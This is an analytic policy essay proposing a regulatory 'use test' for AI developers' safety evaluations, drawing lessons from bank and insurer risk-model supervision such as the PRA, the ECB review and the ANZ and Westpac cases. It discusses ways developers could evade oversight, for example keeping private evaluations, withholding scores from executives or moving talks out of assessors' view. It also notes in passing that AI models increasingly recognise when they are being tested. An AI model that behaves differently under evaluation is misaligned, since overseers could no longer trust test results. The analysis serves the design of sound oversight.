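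Outside tests can also become compliance-only evaluations. A developer might welcome testers every quarter and publish their reports, but still base its decisions on private results. To rule this out, someone has to check whether the reports change anything. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer publish the recommendations it accepts, a plan for carrying them out and its reasons for rejecting the rest. This would be a modest use test for outside findings. Anthropic's one-day repair after METR's visit would pass it easily, although fixing a software fault is much easier than postponing a release.

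An embedded assessor can see both what the AI model can do and how the developer relies on those abilities. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators access to records including logs of elicitation, deployment decisions and board minutes. Evaluators could also attend meetings and read internal messages. An assessor with that access could rerun the security team's test, find the score of 55 and trace the decision that followed from it. This is much better evidence than a supervisor could get from the developer's filings alone.

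But access does not create an obligation. Like the supervisors Wills proposes, an assessor who found the higher score would have found a breach only if a use test was in force. The first embedded assessments might not look for a second set of evaluations. Charnock and colleagues put monitoring, security controls and the behaviour of AI models first, and leave decision-making and compliance with published safety frameworks for later. A regulator that wanted to enforce a use test would have to bring those later subjects forward and make sure that the findings reached it. Under the present recommendations, assessors would go to a government body only when a company's own oversight had failed to deal with a serious problem.

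Staff who are wary of an assessor may also move sensitive discussions to channels the assessor can't see. Lawyers may advise against sharing documents at all, because a court can order an outsider to hand them over. A court made Capital One, an American bank, produce a consultant's report on a theft of its data. Legal protection for assessors' records would ease the lawyers' concern. Private discussions are harder to prevent, but a company that has to coordinate hundreds of people will struggle to keep its real decision process entirely hidden for long.

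The two approaches therefore work better together. Outside tests give the regulator a figure that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty or effort, embedded assessors show how the developer makes decisions, and a use test makes it a breach for the developer to rely on one set of evaluations while filing another. The main constraint is a shortage of qualified staff. At $1 million each, second-level audits of ten developers would cost only about $10 million a year, but few organisations have people who can do them, and those people also have new AI models to test.

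### What a developer would fall back on

If a regulator rejects a firm's own risk model, an insurer falls back on the standard formula and a bank on the standardised approach. These calculations may fit the firm badly, but it stays in business, the regulator still has a number, and everybody knows in advance what will happen. AI still has no agreed equivalent, so a regulator that rejects a developer's evaluations has no standard way to calculate which safeguards the AI model needs.

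The simplest way to fill the gap is to presume that the AI model is dangerous, but that may be too harsh for a regulator to use. Suppose an insurer loses approval for its internal model and its capital requirement rises from £100 million to £125 million. If capital costs 8 per cent a year, the penalty is £2 million a year, which a supervisor can impose without much hesitation. If the strictest safeguards kept an AI model off the market and cost its developer £50 million a month, the regulator would face intense pressure to accept weak evidence that the developer uses the evaluations itself. A fallback needs to be unattractive enough that developers prefer to pass, but not so severe that the regulator won't apply it.

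A standard set of tests, run by the regulator or an accredited evaluator, would be closer to the standard formula. Regulators of food, medical devices and car emissions already operate their own test environments. Secure facilities for testing AI models without exposing them are less mature. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute that used software from OpenMined, a developer of privacy tools. The trial covered only small systems outside commercial use. The tests would also need constant renewal, because AI models improve quickly and increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The regulator could allow for weak elicitation by adding a margin, for example by treating a standard score of 40 per cent as 55 per cent.

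Standard tests could also serve as a floor for developers that pass the use test, though Basel's 72.5 per cent would not be suitable. A standardised capital figure is a rough estimate that may overstate a bank's risk, so it is reasonable to let the bank report somewhat less. A test score is usually a lower bound on what an AI model can do. If outside testers got a model to complete 45 per cent of a set of tasks, a 72.5 per cent floor would let the developer report about 33 per cent, less than the testers had seen the model do. The developer should have to use the higher of its own score and the outside one.

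Banks must also meet a leverage ratio, which requires their highest-quality capital to equal at least 3 per cent of their total exposures, regardless of how risky their models estimate those exposures to be. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer without approved evaluations from giving a new AI model wider permissions, or more users, than the previous one had. An inspector could check this from access records without judging any test. The rule would be unfair to a developer whose new AI model was safer than the old one, and a more capable AI model could be dangerous even with the same permissions. The rule would therefore suit a pause of a few weeks better than a permanent regime.

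AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial stake in assessing risk. A developer might then pay a higher premium the less convincing its evaluations were, instead of facing the full consequence all at once. But an insurer pays only up to the policy limit, and it would be pricing catastrophes for which it has no claims history. It would also need a way to judge the developer's evaluations, and might well end up asking whether the developer relied on them itself.

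The most workable arrangement is probably to make a developer that fails the use test keep its new AI model at the permissions of the previous one while an outside team runs the standard tests. The result, with the margin added, would then determine the safeguards until the developer had fixed its own evaluations. If the tests took four weeks, the developer in the example would lose about £50 million, a painful but limited loss, and the regulator would then know what to require. This can't work until someone has written the standard tests and agreed on the safeguards for each result. For insurers, that work was complete before the first internal model came up for approval under Solvency II.

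## How supervisors have enforced the use test

A ready-made calculation gives insurance and bank supervisors a penalty they can apply at short notice. But they still have to discover that a firm isn't really using its risk model, prove it, and choose a fitting response. The public record is fuller for banks than for insurers. It shows supervisors acting firmly against unapproved models and poor measurement, but responding mostly with letters and recommendations when firms made weak use of their models.

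### From a repair plan to the loss of the model

Until the 2024 reforms, a British insurer had to meet every requirement to have its internal model approved. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS17/16 Solvency II internal models* told insurers that approval would not rest on an "on-balance" judgement. An insurer could not make up for a weak area by adding a general margin to its capital. If the PRA found a single shortfall, it had to reject the application or delay it until the insurer had fixed the problem, as the law firm Clifford Chance explains in *Countdown to Solvency UK* (2024). Having only these two options would make it hard for a supervisor to act on a modest failure of use, such as a board that seldom discussed the results of an otherwise good model.

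The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) now has several steps in between. It described them in a draft policy (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2023) and announced no change to the sequence when it finalised the policy in February 2024. The table lists them roughly in order of severity.

| Measure | What happens to the insurer | When the PRA would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair plan | It must restore compliance by a deadline | The model no longer meets the requirements |
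| Requirement safeguard | It must limit part of its business or its use of the model | The model has a weakness that the insurer can repair |
| Add-on for a known limitation | It holds extra capital until it repairs the model | The weakness makes the capital figure slightly too low |
| Add-on for a significant deviation | It holds extra capital and must disclose the amount | The model misstates the insurer's risks more seriously |
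| Removal of part of the model | It uses the standard formula for the risks or businesses concerned | Repairs and add-ons have not worked |
| Loss of the whole model | It uses the standard formula for everything | Exceptional cases, after the PRA has tried narrower measures |

Refusing a first application is less disruptive than withdrawing a permission, because the insurer keeps using the standard formula instead of having to switch to it. The PRA can also use its formal enforcement powers, which include fines, if an insurer ignores a safeguard.

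Removing part of an internal model could be a suitable response when an insurer doesn't use that part. Suppose an insurer's underwriters rely on another tool instead of the model's storm section, while the rest of the company uses the model properly. The PRA could move storm risk to the standard formula and keep the rest of the model in place. The insurer's board would first have to approve a transition plan covering the timetable, the resources and how to combine the two calculations. But the PRA doesn't expect to take this step routinely, and it would try more targeted measures first.

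### Extra capital for a known weakness

The add-on for a known limitation was new in 2024. It covers what the rules call a residual model limitation, an aspect of the model that leaves the insurer unable to comply in some of the circumstances in which it will use the model. A typical cause is a lack of data on a new type of investment. The limitation must not amount to significant non-compliance, and the PRA generally expects the insurer to be able to fix it.

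Suppose an insurer's internal model produces a capital requirement of £500 million, and the PRA judges that thin data make the figure £20 million too low. The PRA can permit the insurer to use the model but impose a £20 million add-on, which raises the requirement to £520 million. An insurer with only £510 million would then breach its Solvency Capital Requirement and face the same consequences as for any other capital shortfall. The PRA can also set the add-on as a percentage of the model's figure. At 4 per cent, the add-on would rise to £24 million if the model's figure rose to £600 million.

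A capital add-on works better when a model measures risk wrongly than when an insurer fails to use the model. A supervisor can estimate how much risk the missing data might hide, but can hardly put a figure in pounds on a board's neglect of the model. A requirement safeguard fits the use test better because it changes what the insurer does. For example, the PRA could cap an insurer's investment in a new type of asset until its model can measure the risks properly.

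An add-on can create the kind of gap that the use test is meant to close. Because it sits outside the internal model, the insurer's managers in the example could go on making decisions with £500 million while the regulator required £520 million. During the consultation, several insurers objected that safeguards would weaken firms' ownership of their models. The PRA replied in its final policy statement, *PS2/24* (2024), that an insurer keeps the method its board has agreed and the add-on is applied on top. The regulator at least knows about this gap, which it would not if the insurer kept a second set of figures to itself.

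The public will know less, because after the consultation the PRA dropped its proposal that insurers disclose these add-ons. It said that secrecy would protect insurers' intellectual property, avoid swings in their share prices and help smaller firms compete. In 2027 it will publish a summary of how it has used its safeguards, without identifying individual insurers. An outsider therefore can't tell from an insurer's published solvency report whether it has one of the new add-ons, let alone whether weak use of the model was a reason for it. One respondent feared that the PRA would approve many models that fell short of the standards, and asked it to say how often it expected to use the new measures. The PRA declined, because the answer would depend on the quality of the models insurers submitted.

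The PRA now also expects each insurer with an internal model to attest every year that the model meets the requirements, or to confirm that it has a credible plan to fix it if it does not. According to Clifford Chance, the chief risk officer or someone of similar rank will generally sign. The attestation gives a senior person a reason to ask questions, but its value depends on the checks behind it. New Zealand's bank regulator relied heavily on similar declarations, and two large banks broke its rules for years before anyone noticed.

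### Unapproved models in New Zealand

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand allowed four banks, ANZ, ASB, BNZ and Westpac, to calculate their capital requirements with their own risk models, provided it had approved the models. This permission was valuable because it could reduce the capital a bank needed. According to MPA's *Report says a "culture of acceptance of legacy models" is to blame*, figures published in February 2019 showed that ANZ needed just over half as much capital for each NZ$100 of mortgage lending as Kiwibank, which used the standardised approach.

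In return, the banks' directors had to declare twice a year that their bank had complied with its conditions and was controlling its risks. Deloitte's *Section 95* (2019), an independent review of ANZ, notes that the Reserve Bank historically did not inspect banks on site to check that they were complying, so it relied heavily on the directors.

Westpac's problems came to light first. The news site interest.co.nz reported the bank's modelling errors in December 2016, and some of them went back nine years, according to its later article *Very disappointed RBNZ increases Westpac NZ's capital requirements*. Westpac estimated that its corrections had added more than NZ$1 billion to its risk-weighted assets, the site reported. The Reserve Bank then used section 95 of its governing law to require a report from an independent reviewer.

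The reviewer found that 17 of the 35 capital models Westpac was using had never been approved. The bank had used another 21 unapproved models at some point since receiving its permission in 2008. It also lacked the controls and documentation that the permission required. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac capital requirements increased after breaching regulatory obligations* (2017) records that the bank had not tried to reduce its capital and appeared to have stayed well above the required level.

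The Reserve Bank of New Zealand still raised each of Westpac's minimum capital ratios by two percentage points, which would be NZ$1 billion for a bank with NZ$50 billion of risk-weighted assets. The minimum for total capital rose to 10 per cent, or 12.5 per cent with the standard buffer. In practice, the tighter limit was Westpac's own promise to stay above 15.1 per cent until it had fixed the problems. It had 18 months to fix them or risk losing its permission. In November 2019, the Reserve Bank's *Westpac successfully completes remediation process* (2019) announced that Westpac could keep its permission and that the extra requirement would end on 31 December. By then Westpac had built new credit risk models and submitted them for approval, and the Reserve Bank thought the bank was ahead of its peers in several areas.

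ANZ's breach concerned its capital for operational risk. In December 2014, without the Reserve Bank's approval, the bank stopped running an earlier model. It took the result of that model's final run and increased it each year in line with the growth of its business, according to ANZ's *Operational Risk Capital non-compliance* (2019). ANZ calculated this part of its capital without a working risk model for more than four years, and its directors signed about eight declarations of compliance in that time.

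In November 2017, just after the Westpac case, the Reserve Bank said that the other three large banks were complying with the rule on approved models (Ruth, 2017, *Reserve Bank says three of the big four banks are compliant*). ANZ had by then been in breach for almost three years. The breach came to light only in April 2019, during a review that the Reserve Bank had encouraged ANZ to carry out.

The penalty followed within weeks. In May, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand announced in *Reserve Bank censures ANZ* (2019) that ANZ had lost its permission to model operational risk and had to use the standardised approach. Its capital requirement for operational risk rose by NZ$277 million, or around 60 per cent, to NZ$760 million. That increase is the difference between ANZ's figure and the standardised one, so it doesn't show what an approved model would have required. If capital costs 8 per cent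 a year, holding the extra amount costs about NZ$22 million annually. Losing the model was therefore a much stronger deterrent than the maximum fine for an offence under section 95, which was NZ$2 million according to interest.co.nz.

Deloitte found complacency at ANZ, too much trust in key individuals and too little demand for evidence, but no evidence that the bank's culture encouraged deception. Some assurances to the board meant only that nobody had noticed a problem. ANZ had also been slow to respond to concerns that the Reserve Bank raised in 2017, and the Westpac case had not prompted it to check its own models thoroughly.

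In November 2019, the reviewers learned that ANZ was also using several unapproved credit models, a problem that had begun about ten years earlier. MPA reports that ANZ had sometimes asked the Reserve Bank to approve small changes to models that the bank had never had approved as a whole. The regulator had therefore handled these requests, apparently without realising that the models themselves were unapproved. It concluded in *ANZ capital requirements s95 report completed* (2020) that ANZ's compliance processes had historically lacked rigour, though the bank remained well capitalised. An outside party had until June 2021 to confirm that ANZ had carried out all of Deloitte's recommendations from the review of directors' declarations (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2019). That deadline was more than six years after ANZ shut down the model.

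In these cases, the banks mainly breached approval requirements. ANZ also breached reporting requirements, because its directors declared that the bank was complying when it was not. Westpac may well have relied on its unapproved models for everyday lending, but a bank that fully uses a model still breaks the law if it fails to get the model approved.

The ANZ case has more to do with use, although the Reserve Bank based its censure on the unapproved calculation and the directors' declarations. If managers had depended on the operational risk model to set limits or choose controls, somebody would probably have complained when it stopped running. Instead, the figure went into the capital calculation year after year, and nobody missed the model behind it. The model was the banking equivalent of a compliance-only evaluation. A supervisor enforcing the use test would have had a good chance of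 uncovering the breach by asking an operational risk manager how the model's latest results had affected a decision.

### What the European Central Bank found

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the countries that take part in European banking supervision, was much more intrusive. It launched a review of banks' internal models in 2016, and its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019, according to the ECB (2021). The investigations covered credit risk, market risk and the risk that the other party to a financial contract defaults. The review left out operational risk because the Basel Committee had decided to stop banks from using their own models for it.

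The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings, about 30 per cent of which were of high severity. Banks could generally keep using their models, but many had to change them or hold more capital in the meantime. The ECB had issued or was preparing 253 formal decisions, and 74 per cent contained at least one limitation, meaning a restriction on how the bank could use a model or a correction to its results. These limitations and the model changes that the ECB approved during the review raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by an estimated 12 per cent, or €275 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, that corresponds to €22 billion of capital.

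Those figures measure the enforcement of modelling standards. The ECB examined the use test for credit risk models separately, in a lighter review of 55 banks that relied on questionnaires, documents and short visits. It counted 639 practices that deviated from its guide to internal models, of which 132 concerned model use, the largest category. Two-thirds of the banks left their risk estimates out of some internal processes where the ECB encouraged their use. The main gaps were in collecting overdue debts and early warning of borrowers in trouble. Several banks also had no proper procedure for borrowers with a missing or outdated rating.

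The ECB sent all 55 banks letters with recommendations, which had no legal force. It reserved binding demands for breaches of the law. It found 45 breaches at 21 banks, though it later dropped one after the bank produced new evidence. The largest group, 14, concerned the independent checking of models. No more than four concerned model use, even though that was where banks most often fell short of the ECB's expectations.

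One explanation is that most banks met the legal minimum and the ECB's guide set a higher standard. Another is that the legal test is too vague for a supervisor to prove a breach, especially after a short visit. Both may be true. The ECB also noticed that it tended to order better documentation, analysis or justification where the rules left banks free to design their own approach, and was more likely to order a change in practice where the rules were specific. The use test leaves firms a great deal of freedom, so enforcing it this way could easily produce more paperwork without changing many decisions.

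The ECB had some reason to put its effort elsewhere, because it believed that organisational requirements such as the use test mattered less than modelling choices in explaining why banks' risk-weighted assets differed, though it said it could not demonstrate this. The on-site teams examined estimates of losses after default in many of the models for loans to households and small businesses, and 95 per cent of those investigations produced at least one high-severity finding. These banks had been subject to a use test throughout, so the duty to use a model had not been enough to keep it accurate.

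### What an AI regulator would need

The New Zealand and European cases differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and some of the ECB's findings arose because national authorities had read the rules differently. Still, the contrast strongly supports giving an AI regulator the right to inspect developers on site. Declarations by ANZ's directors did not disclose that a model had been out of use for four years. An inspector who asked to see the model's latest run might have discovered this in an afternoon. At an AI developer, an inspector could choose a filed safety evaluation, ask staff to run part of it on the AI model currently in internal use, and ask who received the last result and what they did with it.

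The inspectors would also need time to prepare. The ECB spent about a year writing its guide, standard data requests and inspection methods before on-site work began, and it finished the project five years after the launch. The teams included staff from the ECB, national authorities and outside firms. Experts who had not taken part in an investigation then checked its report for consistency, and specialist groups compared findings across banks so that similar faults led to similar demands. A regulator supervising ten AI developers could manage with fewer layers of review, but it would still need someone to make sure that companies with the same fault were treated the same way.

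Deadlines for AI developers would have to be much shorter than those in banking. More than 40 per cent of the ECB's binding demands gave banks between 12 and 18 months, and only a quarter gave them less than a year. An AI developer might replace its leading AI model two or three times in 12 to 18 months. When a fault made a bank's capital requirement too low, the ECB imposed a limitation at once and lifted it when the bank had fixed the fault. An AI regulator could similarly restrict who may use an AI model while the developer repairs its evaluations, although it would first need a substitute for banking's standard formula, which has no equivalent in AI.

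British experience suggests that checking full compliance with detailed standards is expensive. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that the old approval system had protected policyholders effectively but had cost insurers and the regulator more than was ideal. It now aims to decide on a complete application within six months, which would be too slow for most AI releases. An AI regulator would do better to approve a developer's evaluation system once and then check how the developer applies it to each new AI model.

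The PRA also compares insurers' internal models against its own quantitative indicators, which it refused to publish because insurers might aim for the indicators instead of measuring their risks. An AI regulator could likewise keep some of its reference tests and expected scores private, but it would need its own technical staff to create and update them.

The table gives a rough estimate, based on illustrative assumptions, of the staff needed to enforce a use test at ten AI developers. The figure of two resident supervisors per company matches the minimum number of resident inspectors at an American nuclear power plant, and the other figures are guesses about a workable minimum. A full-time investigator is assumed to work 44 weeks a year.

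| Work | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Resident supervision | Two people at each developer, who read records, attend meetings and interview staff | 20 |
| Technical investigations | Five people for six weeks, twice a year at each developer | 14 |
| Central technical team | Maintains reference tests and compares findings between companies | 15 |
| Legal work and follow-up | Drafts decisions and checks that developers have made repairs | 6 |
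| Total | | 55 |

At £200,000 a person, including overheads, the total would be £11 million a year. Doubling the resident supervisors and the investigations would require 89 people and cost about £18 million a year. Either sum is small beside the cost of developing advanced AI models, so an industry levy could cover it. Recruiting these people would be harder than funding them, because the regulator would need staff who can tell a demanding safety evaluation from a weak one, and AI developers want to hire the same people.

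A new regulator could start with fewer people if it concentrated on one type of decision. Internal deployment would be a good choice, because developers make those decisions often and record the results in access settings. A team of 15 could sample recent decisions at each company, trace each one to an evaluation, and order changes where it found no connection. It should have the power to issue binding orders from the start, since the ECB's letters on model use left the banks free to carry on as before.

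## Whether risk models that firms must use are still gamed

If the argument for a use test is right, a firm will keep a figure accurate when its own decisions depend on it. But if firms can rely on a risk model and still distort its results, proof that they use it is much weaker evidence that the model is accurate. Bank lending is the best test of this prediction, because banks report how likely each borrower is to default in the coming year, and researchers can later count how many defaulted.

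### German loans: reported risk and actual defaults

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 had chosen to calculate their required capital from their own estimates of default. These banks switched one loan portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve the risk models for each. From 2008 to 2012, the same bank's estimates could therefore determine its required capital for some loans but not yet for others.

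The banks predicted defaults closely in 2008, and slightly overpredicted them in the next four years, for loans whose capital requirements did not depend on the estimates. When requirements did depend on the estimates, they were too low in all five years, averaging 1.8 per cent while between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent of the loans defaulted each year. The error was proportionally largest for the quarter of loans that looked safest, which had an average reported default probability of 0.06 per cent and an actual default rate of 0.53 per cent. A given understatement also reduces required capital most for such loans, because the requirement rises fastest with default probability when that probability is low. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

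A bad year can make a bank's accurate estimates look deliberately low, because borrowers tend to default together. Suppose a bank correctly gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 1 per cent chance of default. If the defaults are independent, more than 15 will occur about one year in 20. If the borrowers' fortunes have a correlation of 0.12, the lowest value in Basel's formula for large companies, more than 30 will occur about as often. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, proposes a correction to the standard statistical test for comparing estimated and actual defaults. This problem affects the German result less, because the recession also affected the loans whose estimates proved accurate.

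The two sets of loans might still have gone to different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same company in the same year from two banks, only one of which had its capital requirement set by the estimate. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower. For a typical borrower, the bank needed €5.19 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending, instead of the €5.85 to €6.09 that the higher estimate would have required.

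Interest rates give the best clue to what the banks believed. The register doesn't record them, so the researchers estimated them from repayment patterns and companies' accounts, producing 11,759 yearly observations. Loans under the approved models carried an average rate of 8.8 per cent, against 7.9 per cent for the others, although the banks reported them as safer. A bank that believed its own low estimate would have had to charge less or risk losing the borrower to a competitor. The higher rates suggest that the banks knew about risks missing from their reported figures. Final losses on these loans were also 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher, fairly close to the 0.9 points of extra interest. The banks seem to have had a second measure of risk, though it may have existed only in their loan officers' judgement.

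There are more innocent explanations. Suppose three banks put a company's chance of default at 1, 2 and 3 per cent, and the truth is 2. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, so only its estimate enters the register. But a bank misled in this way would charge too little, and these banks charged more. The interest rates are more consistent with another explanation, that the approved models were hard to change while loan officers could adjust prices freely. Behn and colleagues doubt it because capital requirements matched losses even less well where banks had more discretion over their estimates, but they had too few observations for a firm statistical test.

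The timing suggests that the banks understated risk when they assessed new loans, rather than simply lowering old estimates. A borrower's estimate did not change significantly when its existing loan moved to the new regime. But estimates for loans granted in the year after the reform, measured in 2009, understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans granted in the year before it. The researchers suspect that banks left unfavourable "soft" information, such as a poor opinion of a company's managers, out of new assessments. This would make the inputs more favourable without any change to the model.

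All 45 banks were subject to a use test, which required a bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before the model could be approved. Their experience suggests that use does not guarantee accuracy. In the earlier formula b/(u·c), b was zero before approval, because a low estimate saved no capital, and positive afterwards. Three years of prior use therefore showed only how well the model worked when the bank had nothing to gain from a low estimate. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it approved a developer's safety evaluations based on their record from before high scores triggered any limits.

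Enforcement was also weak. Supervisors did not see the interest rates on individual loans, so they could not compare the risk a bank reported with the rate it charged. A high rate on one loan would have proved nothing, because Basel II let prices reflect more than the probability of default, but consistently higher rates on the loans reported as safer should have prompted questions. The German evidence therefore shows that requiring banks to use their own models did not outweigh the capital they could save by understating risk, and that nobody checked whether they used the models in loan pricing, where the discrepancy would have appeared.

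### Different banks, the same borrowers

American regulators collect banks' estimates of how likely companies are to default on large loans that several banks share. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates that 15 banks reported for 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. It measured each estimate against the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median and another's 69 per cent above it.

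Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. When a bank's ratio of high-quality capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower, its risk estimates were on average 0.07 points lower. The link was stronger for loans that made up a large part of the bank's portfolio, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for private companies, whose finances outsiders can't easily check.

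The study did not compare the low estimates with actual defaults, so it does not prove that they were wrong. A bank that is comfortable with risk might hold little capital and honestly consider its borrowers safe. But the link between low capital and low estimates also held within individual banks over time, which is hard to explain by a lasting difference in attitude.

The study also offers more direct evidence on whether banks use the probabilities they report. For the eight banks with enough data, Plosser and Santos examined how well those probabilities, together with the terms of each loan, explained the interest rate. The probabilities and terms explained less at banks with less capital, which apparently reported lower probabilities and also relied on other information when setting rates. Eight banks is a small sample, but an AI regulator could use the same method to check how well a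 developer's filed scores predict the access permissions and safeguards the developer chooses. If the scores predict very little, the developer is probably deciding on some other basis.

The use test these banks faced was comparatively loose. American rules required a bank's capital calculations to be consistent with its internal risk management, and some banks in the sample were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. Plosser and Santos also note that the rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly. Their results are therefore better evidence about a weak use test than about the limits of a strong one.

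Other researchers have found a less uniform pattern. Firestone and Rezende, in work for the Federal Reserve Board, found that nine banks gave substantially different probabilities of default for shared loans, but that only a few banks' estimates were systematically high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes such differences to banks' risk models and private information as well as their incentives. A large gap between two banks' estimates is therefore a reason for a supervisor to investigate, but is not enough to show gaming.

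### Trading risk when capital is scarce

Banks also report a value-at-risk for their trading, usually the loss they expect to exceed on only one day in 100. If that figure is accurate, losses should exceed it about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. This is true whether the bank trades cautiously or aggressively, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure. The number of times losses exceed the figure is therefore a fairly clean measure of its accuracy.

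*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from 16 American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to what an accurate model would produce, but the average was 0.09 up to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The banks seem to have reported cautiously in calm markets, and their figures were least reliable in the crisis, when supervisors most needed them.

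Because sudden market movements would have caused some of the extra breaches at every bank, the researchers compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Banks with little equity also raised their reported risk less after volatile markets, which suggests they were using their freedom to choose the model's assumptions. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found more direct evidence of this. Reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, holding period and amount of past data a bank used, and banks with low equity chose less conservative methods.

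Basel had tried to deter understatement with a penalty. A bank's capital requirement for trading was its ten-day value-at-risk multiplied by 3, and the multiplier rose in steps to 4 as the bank accumulated breaches over a year. Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is $100 million and it reports $70 million. If its losses follow a normal distribution, it will have about 13 breaches a year, enough for the highest multiplier. It will then need $280 million of capital, less than the $300 million an honest report would have required. The multiplier alone would therefore not deter the bank, though it would also have to explain the breaches to its supervisor.

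Banks faced closer scrutiny once they had five breaches in a year. Begley and colleagues found that banks just above this threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. They argue that a bank just above the threshold has already faced much of the penalty for being caught, so it has less reason to avoid understating its risk. They also argue that model quality is unlikely to change abruptly at the fifth breach. Part of the difference could still come from lasting flaws in the models of the banks with more breaches.

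These banks used their trading models in daily risk management, as Basel's rules required, and banks commonly set traders' limits with them. But a lower value-at-risk gives a trader more room under the limit, as it did for JPMorgan's traders after a model change in 2012. Traders and the people managing the bank's capital could therefore both gain from a model that understated risk. Using a model creates pressure to make it accurate only if its users lose when it is wrong, and a rule requiring use doesn't ensure that they do. An AI developer has the same problem if the team that relies on a safety evaluation also wants to launch the product.

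*Rational blinders*, a theoretical paper, argues that if a regulator responds to optimistic risk models only by raising capital requirements, more banks may adopt such models to get around the rules.

### Insurers

Insurers' internal models are subject to the strictest use test, but there seems to be no published study of them comparable to the three on banks. One-in-200-year losses are too rare for researchers to count breaches. Researchers also can't compare insurers' estimates of the same quantity across thousands of shared customers, as they can with banks' estimates for shared borrowers. EIOPA has asked insurers to run their models on a common set of benchmark investments, which can show how much the models differ but not which of them are right. The early British figures on changes to internal models can't show whether insurers game them either.

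American life insurers used a different technique, transferring obligations to less regulated companies in the same group. Koijen and Yogo (2016), in *Shadow Insurance*, found that the amount transferred grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. An insurer could do this without altering any risk model, and American capital rules for insurers relied mainly on prescribed formulas. The finding therefore does not show whether a use test keeps a model accurate, but it does show that a firm can leave its calculation unchanged and move the business that the calculation covers.

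### Company accounts as the chief executive sees them

Accounting has a rule much like a use test, and it applies to far more companies. The American standard SFAS 131, introduced in 1997, and the international standard IFRS 8, in force since 2009, require listed companies to report their segments as management sees them, so that investors can tell how each part of a company is doing. A standard list of business lines would fit many companies badly. A segment is a part of the business whose results the "chief operating decision maker", often the chief executive, regularly reviews to assign resources and judge performance. The company must also reconcile the segment figures with its overall accounts.

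The American change did lead companies to disclose more. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (Berger and Hann, 2003) compared figures that companies had published under the old standard with restated figures for the same year under the new one. Companies reported more segments in greater detail, and some that had presented themselves as a single business turned out to run several. The new information affected analysts' forecasts and the companies' valuations.

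Companies still withheld some information. In *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011) used confidential census records of individual American plants to identify which activities companies had merged in their published segments. A company was more likely to merge an activity when reporting it separately would have helped competitors or, in companies that reported several segments, exposed problems with how managers ran the business. When the International Accounting Standards Board reviewed IFRS 8 in 2013, some investors likewise suspected companies of choosing segments that hid loss-making activities.

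A company can influence what it must publish by changing the reports its chief executive receives. Suppose its truck business loses £40 million and its spare-parts business earns £60 million. If the chief executive gets a separate report on each, the company will probably have to publish both results. If the chief executive gets only a combined report, the company may be able to publish a single profit of £20 million. The company could also reorganise so that one manager runs both businesses, or argue that they are similar enough to combine under the standard.

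Such changes harm the company if the chief executive needs the separate figures. A manager who sees only the £20 million may keep investing in trucks. But if the finance director mentions the £40 million loss in conversation, the company loses very little. Regulators can act when a company's written records show that it broke the rules. Paccar, an American truck maker, paid $225,000 in 2013 to settle charges that included failing to report its parts business separately from its truck sales, as the segment rules required.

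Developers could use the same manoeuvre against a use test for AI, because the proposed rule covers evaluations whose results reach the people making a decision. A developer could give its executives only a pass or a fail, while the score of 55 per cent on hacking tasks stays with the security team. The proposed duty to disclose more alarming results would close much of this gap.

### A reason to know less

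A firm can also respond to disclosure rules by not calculating figures it would rather not disclose. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016) analyses a bank that can create two sets of risk models and show the regulator only one. In this analysis, closer monitoring makes the regulator more likely to find the hidden set, but the bank anticipates this and produces less information.

In their example, a project costs $1 and pays $2 if it succeeds. It may be in any of four equally likely situations. Shareholders sometimes gain from a project that is bad overall, because the bank's lenders bear part of the loss if it fails.

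| Situation | Chance of success | Overall gain | Shareholders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 per cent | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| B | 40 per cent | −$0.20 | $0.22 |
| C | 40 per cent | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
| D | 80 per cent | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The bank can run a detailed test that identifies the situation, or a crude one that shows only whether it is A. If the regulator sees everything, it allows the project after a detailed test only in D, and shareholders gain $0.15 on average. After a crude test that rules out A, the regulator allows the project, because the average overall gain across B, C and D is slightly positive. Shareholders then gain $0.185 on average, so the bank chooses the crude test, and the overall gain is only $0.05.

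If the regulator instead sees the crude test and lets the bank keep the detailed one to itself, the bank invests in B and D but avoids C, and the overall gain doubles to $0.10. In this example, the public is better off if the bank keeps a second set of figures, which a use test forbids. But Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when the bank gains either a great deal or very little from better information, and that some secrecy can help in between.

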